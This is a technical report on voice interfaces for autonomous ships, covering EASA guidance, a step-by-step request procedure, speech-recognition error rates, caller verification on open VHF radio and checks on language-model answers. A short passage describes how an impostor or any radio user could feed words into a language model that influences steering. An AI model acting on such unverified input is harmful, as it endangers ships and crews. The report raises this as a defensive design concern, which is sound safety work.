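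HF-13 requires a way to resolve a confirmed misunderstanding. The paper's remedies include repeating the message with emphasis on the part that went wrong, giving the reason for it, asking a clarifying question, and switching to another channel such as a display. HF-14 requires the system not to interfere with the user's other conversations, although an urgent message may interrupt. Avoiding interference matters more on VHF radio than in a cockpit, because a ship that transmits at the wrong moment can block someone else's call for everyone in range.

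Under HF-15, the system should provide information on its capabilities and limitations. EASA warns that human-like speech can give people too much confidence in a system. A pilot can learn the limits in training, but an officer on a passing ship can learn them only from the opening words of the reply, such as "This is an automated ship. I can report my course, speed and intentions."

The paper's guidance on faults covers an AI system that gives clearances to aircraft by voice, which should be able to detect when its transmitter has failed and its messages are not going out. A ship's interface needs the same ability to address the missing-message row in the hazard table. According to the paper's guidance on explanations, real-time explanations don't help the user in a time-critical situation. A reply should therefore give the manoeuvre first, and the reason only if the user asks for it.

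The objectives describe abilities a system should have but set no numerical thresholds for speed or reliability, so a developer who adopted HF-12 would still have to decide what share of misinterpretations the interface must catch. The objectives are also non-binding guidance. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI rules.

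A proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the user may be elsewhere or absent altogether (EASA, 2026). The announcement mentions no change to the objectives on spoken language. Issue 02 had left large language models for later, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that they are now in scope, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. Including absent users makes the draft more relevant to uncrewed ships, but an absent user is not the same person as an outside caller. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking every applicant what the system should not be used for. Asking this about a conversational interface is a good way to test whether its list of permitted messages is complete.

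### Handling a request step by step

Requests are harder than questions because the answer can commit the ship to an action. Suppose an autonomous ship is on course 250 at 10 knots and has a top speed of 16. A barge 3 nautical miles west and 1 south of it is heading north at 8 knots. If nothing changes, the ship will pass about 1.7 nautical miles behind the barge. The barge's officer misreads the radar and calls, "Change course to 280 and increase speed to maximum." An officer in the NTNU study gave almost the same order.

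1. **Record.** The interface stores the words as a request from a caller who gave the barge's name, for course 280 and speed 16 knots, with the time. It sends nothing to the steering. If the speech recognition is unsure of a number, the interface asks for it again before going on.
2. **Acknowledge.** It replies: "Request received, course 280, maximum speed. I am keeping course 250, speed 10, while I check. Stand by." The second sentence is necessary because a bare readback of a course could sound like acceptance.
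3. **Test.** The planner, the part of the autonomy system that chooses manoeuvres, tries out the whole request against the traffic, the depth of water and the collision regulations.
4. **Refuse or offer.** The planner rejects the request but finds an alternative. The interface replies: "Unable to do both. I can steer 280 at 10 knots, and would then pass 0.7 miles behind you. Do you agree?"
5. **Commit.** If the officer agrees, the planner tests the offer again, because both ships have moved. It then adopts the new course and returns a confirmation to the interface. Only at this point may the interface send "Request accepted. I am altering course to 280."
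6. **Follow up.** The interface keeps the agreement on record until the ships are clear of each other. If the planner has to abandon it, the interface calls the officer at once to cancel it.

The third step shows why the planner must test the request as a whole. If the ship steers 280 but stays at 10 knots, it passes 0.77 nautical miles behind the barge. If it speeds up to 16 knots but stays on 250, it passes about 1.3 nautical miles behind. If it does both, it comes within 10 metres of the barge after a little over 11 minutes, which is a collision. (These figures assume that the course and speed change instantly.) Software that checked the course and speed separately would have approved both.

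The procedure keeps receipt separate from acceptance, and a tester can check this in the logs. The interface may not send a message containing "accepted" or "I am altering" without a matching confirmation from the planner. This requirement doesn't depend on how well the language model understands ships.

Either side can refuse a proposal. EASA asks for systems that can propose alternatives and support them with reasons (HF-08), and that can process the user's rejection of a proposal (HF-05). If the barge's officer turns down the offer, the ship keeps its existing plan and the interface must say so, because a caller may assume that a failed negotiation leaves the matter open. The specification should also limit the number of rounds of negotiation. The ships close by about a fifth of a nautical mile every minute, so a long negotiation can leave too little room for either proposal to work.

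Two kinds of agreement need extra care. Some depend on what the caller does, as in "I will keep my speed if you turn to port". The interface then has to check whether the other ship turns, and the planner needs a safe manoeuvre ready in case it doesn't. Others depart from the collision regulations, such as an agreement to pass on the unexpected side. Any ship that missed the conversation will still expect both ships to follow the rules. A cautious specification would send these requests to the remote operator. EASA's HF-04 takes a similar approach, in which the system prompts a person to cross-check decisions that need validation under the procedures.

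### What the language model is allowed to decide

Two research systems divide the work between language model and planner in different ways. Shin, Lee and Kim (2025) built the first, MARQA, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology to handle agreements made by radio when following the collision regulations strictly would be impractical. A control algorithm first generates avoidance paths by choosing which way the ship turns around each obstacle. The system scores every path for safety, efficiency and compliance with the rules, and keeps the most promising few. The language model receives these paths along with the other ship's question, the earlier dialogue and data on the surroundings. It picks a best and a second-best option and writes the reply.

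The model can therefore choose only among manoeuvres that an algorithm has already calculated, so its list should never include an impossible course such as 2250 degrees. It could still describe the chosen manoeuvre wrongly. The top-ranked manoeuvres could also be unsafe, because a ranking only compares the options with each other. A specification should add a minimum passing distance that every option has to meet before it is given to the model.

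Shin and colleagues report an answer accuracy of 98.55 percent, or about one wrong answer in 69, on a set of navigation questions they compiled. They describe the set as the first of its kind for autonomous ships, so there is little to compare the figure with. The figure also does not measure how much harm a wrong answer would do. If answers are scored simply as right or wrong, naming the wrong rule and naming the wrong side to pass on each count as one error.

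In *CORALL*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem have a language model make the manoeuvring decision itself. They give GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, the distance and bearing of each nearby ship, the predicted closest approach and a risk score. Once a second, the model returns a rule number, an action (turn to port, turn to starboard or stand on, which means keeping course and speed) and a short explanation. Conventional software converts the action into a heading. In simulation, the system avoided collision in all 22 cases of a standard benchmark, with up to three other ships at a time. The model took an average of 0.64 seconds per decision on a low-cost computer of a kind that could be used aboard.

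These results are encouraging for collision avoidance, but the design gives the model a lot of control over the ship's turn. The software calculates the avoiding turn by multiplying several factors, one of which is the model's decision, coded as +1 for starboard, −1 for port and 0 for stand on. If the model wrongly chooses "stand on", the avoiding turn is zero however close the other ship is. The architecture includes a validation stage meant to catch bad decisions, so safety depends on how reliably that stage catches them. Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred compliance with the rules from the ship's behaviour rather than verifying it formally. The 22 cases were not a random sample of encounters, and even if they had been, 22 successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 13 percent.

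The explanations are less reliable than the manoeuvres. In a published example with two other ships, the model's input gives the first ship a risk score of 0.65 and a range of 0.48 nautical miles, and the second a score of 0.62. The explanation assigns 0.65 and 0.48 to the second ship. In an example with three ships, the explanation similarly assigns the first ship's figures to the third. The turn to starboard avoided a collision in both cases. If a conversational interface had read the explanations out over the radio, it would have broadcast false distances to justify a sound manoeuvre. A specification therefore can't treat good steering as evidence that spoken answers will be accurate.

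CORALL takes no input from other ships' officers. Adding a caller's words to the model's input would give anyone with a radio some influence over the steering. MARQA's sequence is safer for handling requests because the caller's words reach the model only after the algorithm has worked out the options. With either design, the interface still needs the planner's confirmation before it promises anything.

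### Who is speaking on an open channel

Anyone with a VHF radio can claim to be the barge, the tanker or the coastguard. Digital selective calling transmits an identity number, but this is only the number someone programmed into the radio, and many conversations begin by voice alone. Honest callers also cause confusion, because a call such as "Ship on my port bow, what are your intentions?" could be meant for any of three vessels. Marine Guidance Note 324, from the United Kingdom's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, warns officers against relying on VHF to avoid collisions, partly because they can't be certain which ship they are talking to.

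An interface can gather evidence about the caller by comparing the name given with the ships broadcasting their positions nearby, and by asking for a position and course. Some shore stations can also measure the direction a radio signal comes from, which would expose a caller who claims to be on a barge but is transmitting from the wrong side of the bay. None of these checks is proof, and each takes time.

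A better approach is to design messages so that little depends on the caller's identity. A truthful report of the ship's plan is true no matter who asks for it. The planner applies the same safety checks to a request from the barge's captain as to one from a teenager with a handheld radio, so the worst result of a false request should be a detour. Repeated detours are still a nuisance, and someone could request them to delay a ship deliberately, so the specification should limit how far and how often the ship will change its route on request.

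Instructions are different because they matter only if they come from an authority. A vessel traffic service may order a ship to stop because of something the ship's sensors can't detect, such as an oil spill or a closed lock. The interface shouldn't ignore a real order or obey an impostor, so the table of message types assigns every instruction to the remote operator, who can telephone the station to check. If there is no time for that, the ship can still take any action its planner finds safe, such as slowing down in open water.

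Because the channel is open, any crew that hears the reply "I will pass behind you" could think it is meant for them. "Barge Anna, this is Northern Star. I will pass behind you, Barge Anna" takes a few seconds longer, but other crews are less likely to misunderstand it. The interface must also keep quiet when a question is for another ship. EASA mentions cues such as a speaker's closing phrases and falling tone of voice, though static can hide the tone.

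### Alternatives to free conversation

Free conversation is attractive because the caller needs no training and can ask about anything. EASA says natural speech is flexible, allows clarification on request, and can build trust if the answers are relevant, unambiguous and timely. In the same paper, EASA warns that natural speech makes misinterpretation more likely, which can add to workload and cause frustration, especially if the user has no other way to get the information.

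Fixed phrases reduce that risk. In the paper's account of procedural language, each message identifies the parameter, its value, any qualifier and how the listener should acknowledge it. "Passing distance, 0.7 nautical miles, astern" follows that pattern. Errors are easier to spot because the listener knows what should come next. However, users must remember the phrases and the order of the parts, and fixed wording works badly for anything that depends on context. HF-16 therefore calls for a syntax that people can easily learn and apply. An outside caller may never have learned it, and most officers don't use the maritime phrases they already know.

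The interface could accept free speech but reply in fixed sentences with blanks for the figures. A language model would interpret "what are you up to, mate?" as a question about intentions, and ordinary software would fill in the reply, "Intention: I will turn to starboard and pass 0.7 miles behind you." With 50 sentence patterns, a panel of officers could review every one before the ship sailed. The interface would answer unusual questions poorly, and a caller who asked one would have to wait for the remote operator. That limitation seems reasonable for a first release, since the most dangerous messages, about turns, speeds and passing distances, fit the patterns well.

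With digital route exchange, one ship sends its planned route as data instead of speech and the other displays it on a chart, so nobody can mishear a number or forget it. Every equipped ship nearby also gets the route without having to ask. But a yacht that has only a VHF radio can't receive it, and the route doesn't show what the ship will do if the yacht turns. The route also needs an expiry time, as a spoken answer does, or officers may rely on a route the ship has abandoned.

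Data-link messages fall between the two. In aviation, controller–pilot data link communications carry clearances and requests as text made up of predefined elements. A pilot can reply WILCO (will comply), UNABLE or STANDBY (received but not yet accepted). The request procedure for ships could use these three replies unchanged. However, officers must look down to read such messages and may not notice them arrive.

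Many officers would prefer a clear manoeuvre to any of these, like the two ferry captains who ranked movement above the radio. Rule 8 of the collision regulations supports them. It calls for action that is positive and made in ample time, and Agyei and colleagues read it as requiring manoeuvres that other vessels can readily see. A visible turn reaches everyone within sight or radar range, whatever language they speak, and it can't contradict what the ship is doing. An early turn also creates more room. If the container ship in the crossing had turned two minutes earlier, it would have passed about 0.88 nautical miles from the tanker instead of 0.73, and the officer might never have called.

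A ship's movement can't show a turn it plans to make after rounding a headland, and a narrow channel may leave no room for a bold alteration of course. A vessel traffic service also needs to know about arrivals hours ahead. Conversation is most useful in these cases, and a specification could limit it to them. A call asking about the ship's intentions would then also be a sign that its movement had not been clear enough, and the interface could pass the call to the planner as a reason to turn sooner.

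## Hearing the question correctly

The rules for replies depend on the interface having understood the question. Suppose a barge named Anna calls the autonomous ship Northern Star: "Northern Star, Northern Star, this is barge Anna, barge Anna. I am turning to course zero nine zero now. Please keep clear of me. Over." The planner needs a structured request instead of a recording, with separate fields for the caller, the ship being called, the type of message, the new course, and the time the turn begins.

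### From sound to fields

HAAWAII, a European research project, built software that makes such records from the radio speech of air traffic controllers and pilots. *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues) describes five main steps, and a ship's interface would need similar ones.

1. Speech detection marks where each transmission begins and ends. If a controller pauses after "taxi" in "lufthansa one alfa taxi november november eight", the software may cut the instruction in two, leaving the aircraft's name in one half and its route in the other.
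2. Speaker classification decides whether a controller or a pilot is talking. At sea it would have to tell ships and shore stations apart.
3. Speech recognition turns the sound into words.
4. Concept extraction turns the words into fields, such as the call sign (the name a station uses on the radio), the type of command, its value and its unit.
5. Validation rejects fields that make no sense, for example a radio frequency that nobody uses in that area, or a left turn and a right turn in the same transmission.

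A conversational interface also has to confirm doubtful items with the caller, because there may be no controller watching a screen to notice a mistake.

Even the first step, dividing the audio into utterances, causes a fair number of errors. In recordings of simulated ground traffic at Frankfurt airport, the software cut 259 of 8,849 utterances in two. The researchers had it rejoin fragments less than 2.5 seconds apart unless they contained two different call signs. This repaired 219 of the cuts and never joined two separate transmissions. Most of the remaining cuts split a call sign. Helmke and colleagues recommend using the signal from the controller's push-to-talk button where possible. A ship can't get that signal from other speakers' radios, but its receiver can detect when a transmission starts and stops.

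### Why a good transcript can be dangerous

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a human's, count the words the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the human's version (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Anna's call has 25 words. If the software writes "five" instead of "nine" and gets everything else right, the word error rate is 1/25, or 4 percent, but the record shows the barge turning to 050 instead of 090. At 8 knots, the barge would be 0.9 nautical miles from its expected position after ten minutes. A second recogniser might drop the repeated names and the final "over". Those five deletions give a word error rate of 20 percent, but the record still contains every fact.

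Speech recognisers often get numbers wrong. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, a 2024 study, found that off-the-shelf recognisers had the most trouble with specialist words such as digits and a code word for the night shift. It also reports that one of them, after further training on police recordings, more often got words like "a" and "the" wrong. Two recognisers with the same word error rate can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous their mistakes are.

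The command recognition rate, the share of spoken commands that the software extracts completely, with the right call sign, type, value and unit, comes closer to what matters. The command error rate is the share it extracts wrongly. If a controller gives 100 commands and the software gets 90 right, gets 4 wrong and misses 6, the recognition rate is 90 percent and the error rate is 4 percent. A ship's interface can ask for a repeat if it detects that it has missed something, but a wrong command looks like any other. Scored this way, Anna's first transcript fails and her second passes. However, the scheme that Helmke and colleagues use weights every part of a command equally, so a ship's developer should also report errors in courses, distances, passing sides and ship names separately.

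### Recognisers on marine radio

*Adaptation and Optimization of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for the Maritime Domain* (Nakilcioglu, Reimann and John, 2023) presents marFM, a speech recogniser for VHF radio developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer CML. It filters noise from the audio, transcribes the speech, and corrects the text. Nakilcioglu's poster, *marFM®, A Multilingual Automatic Speech Recognizer (ASR) for VHF-Radio Communication*, describes how the developers trained it on 56 hours of real radio traffic in English and German and tested it on another 6 hours. They compared it with three setups of freely available software, including Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose recogniser. The word error rates for the four systems were 44.4, 40.6, 37.6 and 31.6 percent. Nakilcioglu claims the best performance for marFM, so the lowest figure should be its own, which means it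 made nearly one error for every three words spoken, even after training on marine radio.

The South Korean voice system seems to do far better. Kim, Ku and colleagues, in *AI-Driven Conversational Voice Communication for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, report a word error rate of 8.2 percent. They ran Whisper, without retraining it, on Korean speech spoken into a microphone. To imitate VHF radio, they removed frequencies outside 300 to 3,000 hertz and added 5 percent white noise. Most errors were in proper nouns, such as the names of piers and destinations. The software also transcribed "ETB" (estimated time of berthing) as "ETV".

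The rest of their system searches a collection of prepared radio scenarios in Korean for the one most like the caller's request. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, then writes the reply using that scenario and AIS data on nearby ships. Everything runs on one computer without an internet connection, which suits a ship. Transcribing a ten-second call took 0.4 seconds and finding the scenario took 4, so together they would fit within a 20-second limit on answers.

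Kim and colleagues judged 96.3 percent of the replies appropriate to the context. They don't give the number of test cases or explain how they scored the replies. An appropriate reply can still contain a wrong distance. Errors were frequent when requests fell outside the prepared scenarios. The researchers warn that real radio traffic is less standardised than their scenarios and that using the system at sea could cause "significant confusion".

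White noise also degrades speech less than radio does. *SeaAlert* (2026) describes a test of Whisper on invented calls, including distress calls, read in 109 synthetic voices with added noise modelled on recordings of marine radio. The word error rate was 29.6 percent with medium noise and 36.2 percent with heavy noise. The language and the version of Whisper may explain part of the difference from the Korean result, but these error rates are much closer to marFM's figures on real radio, which is a reason to distrust the 8.2 percent.

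Accents and place names add to the difficulty. According to *AI Meets Maritime Training* (2025), unadapted Whisper often gets terms for ports and locations wrong, so the researchers retrained it with recordings of South-East Asian speakers in Singapore. Riviera's *Applying AI to radio communications for better ship handling* reports that Captain Sokukcu has tested speech recognition on VHF calls and plans to publish his success rates in the second half of 2026.

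### What aviation adds

Speech is easier to recognise in air traffic control, because the phrases are more regular and the controller's microphone is good. In the HAAWAII recordings, word error rates ranged from 1.8 to 6.2 percent. Helmke and colleagues also tested concept extraction on perfect transcripts, to see how many commands it would still get wrong.

| Recordings | Word error rate | Commands recognised from a perfect transcript |
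|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt ground controllers, simulator | 3.2% | 97.1% |
| Vienna approach controllers, simulator | 3.1% | 99.1% |
| London controllers, live traffic | 1.8% | 92.3% |
| London pilots, live traffic | 4.6% | 91.0% |
| Icelandic en-route controllers, live traffic | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Icelandic en-route pilots, live traffic | 6.2% | 89.2% |

On live traffic, the software failed on about one command in ten even when every word was correct, so a better recogniser alone would not fix the problem. People departed from the expected phrases, and in the Icelandic recordings about a fifth of the words contributed nothing to any command. With real transcripts and all the framework's aids, the software recognised 90 percent of controllers' commands in real time and 93 percent when it processed the recordings afterwards.

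The most useful aid was a list of the aircraft present, taken from surveillance data or flight plans. It raised the command recognition rate by more than 20 percentage points. A pilot may shorten a call sign, or static may obscure a digit, but only a few dozen aircraft are likely to be on the frequency, so the software can look for the call sign that fits best.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which took part in HAAWAII, also studied whether such software is safe at an approach controller's desk. *Safe use of automatic radiotelephony understanding in air traffic control* (2023) reports that DLR assessed two use cases and eight hazardous situations and expected no additional safety risks. The comparison is with existing practice, in which controllers type in their commands by hand and also make mistakes. Helmke and colleagues cite a trial with twelve Vienna controllers in which 4 percent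 of commands were missing or wrong on the radar display with speech recognition, against 11 percent without it. But a controller knows what she has just said and can see whether the display matches. An officer on a passing ship can't see what the interface recorded, so DLR's conclusion doesn't apply to a shipboard interface that answers strangers.

Language models can extract commands with much less training data. *Structured Command Extraction from Air Traffic Control Communications Using Large Language Models* (Mekerishvili, 2025) tested Llama 3.3, a large model from Meta, on about 500 instructions from a Dutch air traffic simulator after giving it five worked examples. Results were measured by F1 score, which combines the share of extracted fields that are right with the share of spoken fields that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.95 on human transcripts and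 0.86 on transcripts from a version of Whisper retrained on air traffic speech. The retrained Whisper had a word error rate of 14.6 percent, compared with 34.8 percent without that training.

These scores are for individual fields, so they are higher than scores for whole commands would be. As a rough guide, if a command has four independent fields and each is right 95 percent of the time, all four are right 81 percent of the time. At 86 percent per field, this falls to 55 percent.

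The Georgia Tech study of pilots' calls is closer to conditions at sea, because pilots at airports without a control tower talk informally and identify themselves loosely. A pilot might call the same aircraft "N123AB", "Cessna 23AB" or "Skyhawk". In *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, Vinodh Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models, without retraining them, on 250 real calls. They gave the models local vocabulary, 50 labelled example calls, and a list of nearby aircraft with their distance and direction from the airport.

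| | Without this context | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 60.6% | 34.0% |
| Correct speaker identified | 63.6% | 94.8% |
| Correct intent identified | 32.8% | 82.8% |

A recogniser that gets a third of the words wrong can still supply enough to identify the speaker most of the time. The software got the speaker's intent wrong in about one call in six, even though it only had to choose from a fixed list of options, such as landing or leaving to the north, and did not have to extract a passing distance.

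The team then used the calls to predict where each aircraft would be two minutes later. Adding the intent to the aircraft's recent track brought the average error down to 0.49 kilometres. When they retrained the same model without the calls, the error rose by 0.60 kilometres. Both figures make the system look more accurate than it would be in use, because the team scored only the closest of ten guesses for each aircraft, and a planner wouldn't know which guess that was. The average error is also slightly larger than the 0.46-kilometre minimum separation in proposed standards, and all the data came from one airport. Still, the calls improved the predictions, and an autonomous ship could use radio calls in the same way before it is allowed to speak.

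### Using the traffic picture

AIS broadcasts from nearby vessels give a ship its own version of the aircraft list. If the recogniser writes "barge Hannah" and the only similar name within radio range is Anna, the interface can correct the name. Fraunhofer CML's *marFM® and marFM® mobile* describes software that picks out the details needed for such comparisons, including vessel names, call signs and positions.

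However, the list can turn a small recognition error into a wrong name that the interface treats as certain. Helmke and colleagues describe a controller who said "lufthansa four four six", which the recogniser transcribed as "four five six". Flights 446 and 457 were both present, and each differed from the transcript by one digit. The software chose 457 because the previous transmission had been for that flight. If two names fit equally well, the interface should ask which ship is calling.

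The caller may also be missing from the list. In the Icelandic data, the software had not predicted 5.5 percent of the call signs that received commands, mainly because one operator's flights were absent from its sources. Leisure boats without AIS would cause the same problem at sea. The software therefore needs to be able to answer "unknown", as the Georgia Tech team's model can, so that it doesn't assign a yacht's call to the nearest container ship.

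A simpler defence is to reject values outside a plausible range. Rejecting any passing distance many times greater than the distance between the ships would have stopped the 70.3-mile error. In HAAWAII, checks on individual commands raised the recognition rate for London pilots from 83.6 to 84.8 percent and cut the error rate from 7.2 to 6.7 percent. The gain was small, probably because most wrong values are still plausible. For example, Anna could well be turning to 050, so a range check would accept it. The interface can catch that error later, once radar shows Anna heading east, but by then the planner may have acted on the wrong course.

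The recogniser can score its confidence in each word from 0 to 1, and the extraction software can score each field. These scores help decide when the interface should ask the speaker to repeat something. The HAAWAII team looked for cut-offs that kept errors low even if fewer commands were recognised, as the controllers wanted. The best cut-offs were between 0.4 and 0.6 for commands and mostly between 0.7 and 0.8 for call signs. A ship's interface could use a higher cut-off for courses and distances than for greetings. When a score falls below the cut-off, "Barge Anna, say again your new course" is better than "Did you say zero five zero?", because a busy officer may answer yes to the second without listening closely.

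### When readback works and when it fails

A high score is no guarantee, so the interface should read back every number that could affect a manoeuvre. *Voice and Text Messaging in Ship Communication* (Porathe, Eklund and Goransson, 2021) gives a small example of the benefit. In a simulator, a shore-based pilot warned four participants by radio about an obstruction at a given latitude and longitude. One of them misunderstood the position, and his readback exposed the error in time. But only two of the four gave a full readback of that message, and only one did so for each of the next two messages. An interface can at least give readbacks more consistently than these participants did.

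Readback catches an error only if the interface repeats the wrong number clearly and the officer notices it. Both steps can fail for the same reason. If static made the officer's "nine" sound like "five" to the interface, it can also obscure the "five" that the interface reads back, and the officer may miss the error because they expect to hear "nine".

In an invented example of 1,000 calls, 900 are clear and 100 are noisy. In clear calls, the software gets the number wrong 1 percent of the time, and officers overlook 5 percent of wrong readbacks. In noisy calls, the rates are 30 and 50 percent. Averaged over all the calls, the software is wrong 3.9 percent of the time and officers would overlook 9.5 percent of wrong readbacks. A developer who measured the software and the officers separately and multiplied these averages would expect about 4 errors in 1,000 calls to get through. The true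 number is about 15, nearly all of them in noisy calls.

The interface can make the two failures less alike by repeating the information in a different form. For example, "You are turning north-east, course zero five zero" lets Anna's officer catch an error in either the direction or the digits. The interface should also wait for a spoken confirmation, because silence may only mean that the officer didn't hear the readback.

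A perfect readback can also confirm a bad message. The simulator study included an impossible instruction to turn tightly around a certain buoy without crossing into the oncoming lane. None of the four participants on the radio questioned it, and one read it back properly. In another case, traffic controllers near the Humber estuary in England told inbound ships to use "the southern part of the inbound lane", and ships often took the outbound lane just south of it, though their officers could have repeated the words correctly. To catch such errors, the interface has to compare the meaning of a message with the chart and the traffic, and state its interpretation of what the caller wants, such as "I understand that you will stay in the inbound lane."

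Software can also check the replies it receives. DLR lists checking pilots' readbacks among the uses of its speech recognition, and *SCOPE* (2026) applies a language model to the same task. On a ship, if the interface announces a turn to starboard and the officer repeats "port", the interface should correct him before he acts. These checks can raise false alarms when the recogniser gets the readback wrong, and each false alarm adds another call to a shared channel.

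### Knowing when to stay silent

Most of the calls a ship receives are for someone else, so even a small error rate produces many unwanted replies. If an interface picks up 200 calls in a day, 4 of them for its own ship, and wrongly treats 2 percent of the other 196 as its own, it answers about 4 calls meant for other ships. About half of its replies then go to people who never called it, and some of those people may think the reply came from the ship they called.

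The interface should normally reply only when it recognises its own name, call sign or identity number. For a call such as "ship on my port bow", it can use the traffic picture to work out which vessels fit the description. If only Northern Star fits, it can answer with both ships' names and ask the caller to confirm. If several fit, it can wait a few seconds for another ship to respond and alert the remote operator. Waiting does little harm when the ships are ten miles apart, but when the caller is half a mile away, it may be better to ask immediately, at the risk of interrupting.

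### Voice compared with text

Text communication does not need a speech recogniser. In the study by Porathe and colleagues, four participants received the pilot's three messages by radio and five received them as text. The text group completed the turn away from the obstruction 2 minutes 15 seconds sooner on average, mainly because the pilot had to speak slowly on the radio and sometimes repeat himself. Two of the four radio listeners wrongly thought that the second message applied only south of a bridge, while all five readers understood it. Three of the five readers asked whether the pilot had meant a different buoy in the impossible instruction.

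With nine people, these differences are only suggestive. If the medium made no difference, a result as lopsided as three out of five against none out of four would come up by chance about one time in eight. A NASA experiment found a slight advantage for speech. *Texting while piloting* (Eklund and Göransson, 2013), the student thesis behind the simulator study, points out that the NASA participants could see each text only for as long as the spoken version lasted. The benefit of text may therefore come from being able to read it again.

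However, people don't always answer text messages. All four radio listeners responded to every message, if only with "OK", but only two of the five readers acknowledged the first one, so the sender couldn't tell whether the other three had read it. These results fit Hodne and Skåden's advice to speak first and confirm by text, but the officer would still have to confirm the figures, by voice or with a button, before the interface treated them as agreed.

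## Checking answers against the autonomy system

Once the interface has correctly recognized the tanker's question, its answer must still match the container ship's plan. Developers have three main designs for producing that answer. In the first, ordinary software inserts live data into fixed sentences, or templates. In the second, a language model drafts the answer from the same data, and the draft goes through an answer check before the interface sends it. In the third, the interface sends the model's draft without a check.

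### Three ways to produce an answer

MIRIAM, a chat interface for people who supervise underwater vehicles, was an early system close to the template design. It collected the mission plan, the vehicle's status and mission reports in a database (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, *MIRIAM*, 2017). A parser turned the operator's question into a database query, and the program built its reply from the records it found. Operators could ask about a vehicle's plan, progress or faults, and follow "Where is Survey0?" with "What about Survey1?" The program also sent warnings unprompted and kept critical ones pinned to the screen. The 2017 demonstration used a video of a simulated mission.

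A year later, Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018), in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, connected MIRIAM to a 2.1-metre survey vehicle during six days of trials in a Scottish sea loch. The vehicle sent its data by underwater sound to a small uncrewed boat, which relayed them over Wi-Fi to a control room ashore. An operator there could query the vehicle during its mission but needed other software to start or abort it. MIRIAM relayed the mission plan and objectives correctly, but the real vehicle's messages had a different format from the simulator's, which affected the vehicle's GPS location. A template guarantees only that a sentence matches a database field, which may hold the wrong value.

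Templates add almost no delay and can't produce made-up figures, but they don't cover unusual questions. The software can also pick the wrong template and, for example, report the present course when the officer asked about the next one.

A language model that receives the data and answers without a check can handle far more questions and start speaking as soon as it has produced the first few words. But it may not repeat the data faithfully. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a language model an altered drug dosage, and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. Similarly, if a ship's autonomy system plans an unusual turn to port, a model trained on thousands of descriptions of starboard turns might "correct" the direction.

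A newer model with good data also makes mistakes. In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted structured descriptions of road scenes from camera images, maps, and the position and speed of each road user. Human reviewers had to correct at least one thing in 46 percent of 3,189 descriptions. Each description contained many judgements about what was influencing the car, so the figure is not an error rate for a single sentence about passing distance. It does suggest that a model's answers need checking even when the model has been given the right data.

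Solatorio designed a check for numbers in answers about statistics. The language model attaches a tag to each number, linking it to a record with a subject, date, value and unit. Ordinary software then compares the number with the record under a chosen rule. The rule can require an exact match, allow rounding, accept equivalent units, or allow a tolerance if the sentence includes a word such as "about". A number that has no tag or fails the rule counts as unverified. The display software adds the "verified" mark itself, so the model can't produce one by writing the word. The comparison takes negligible time compared with drafting the answer.

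The design needs several changes for radio. On a screen, readers can see that a number lacks a mark, but an officer listening to VHF can't, so the system must withhold any message that contains an unverified number. The rounding rules must also suit navigation. In Solatorio's example, a growth rate of 5.7 percent may appear as 6 percent if the rule allows whole numbers, and the same rule would turn a passing distance of 0.66 miles into one mile. Most importantly, his check covers only numbers, so it would accept "I will pass 0.6 miles ahead of you" from a ship that plans to pass 0.6 miles behind. A check for ships must also test words such as "port", "ahead" and "not".

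| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Flexibility | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates filled from live data | Invented facts and unexpected wording | Wrong template, or wrong data in the field | Prepared questions only | Almost none |
| Generated text with an answer check | Statements that contradict the data | Errors in the data, and claims the check misreads | Any question whose answer the check can match to data | The whole draft must be ready before speech begins, and a rejected draft costs more time |
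| Generated text with data but no check | Nothing for certain, though invention becomes less likely | Any kind of false statement | Almost any question | Speech can begin with the first words |

A language model can also choose among finished options instead of writing. Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues tried this for air traffic controllers at the German Aerospace Center in *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (2025). A conventional solver program calculates several ways to keep two aircraft apart. The controller states preferences in ordinary language, and the language model filters and ranks the solver's options to suit them. The model succeeded in most cases on an artificial set of preferences and options, and the researchers analysed the failures as limitations that future systems must allow for. *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface (Version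 1.0.0)* (Berro, Stefani and Christensen, 2026) is a later prototype, released as software, that picks the solver's option closest to a controller's instructions in a simulated control environment.

In its review of earlier work, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) notes that limiting a model to filtering or ranking a solver's options preserves the solver's safety guarantees. The review also lists invented content, sensitivity to prompt wording, and delay as recurring problems with language models in air traffic control. However, the solver guarantees only separation. If the controller asks for one aircraft to turn and the model picks an option that turns the other, the two stay apart but the controller doesn't get what she asked for.

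A ship's interface could use this idea by having ordinary software write 30 true sentences from the current data and letting the model pick which to send. Every reply would then agree with the data, though it might not answer the officer's question.

### The answer check step by step

The check compares a draft answer with a single consistent picture of the ship and its surroundings. Otherwise, it might compare the course with one plan and the passing distance with a later one.

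1. **Freeze the state.** The interface copies the ship's position, course, speed and current plan, together with the tracks of nearby vessels. It stores the time and the plan's version number with the copy.
2. **Draft.** The language model receives the question and the frozen state, and writes an answer.
3. **Split.** Software divides the draft into claims, each of which states one thing that can be true or false.
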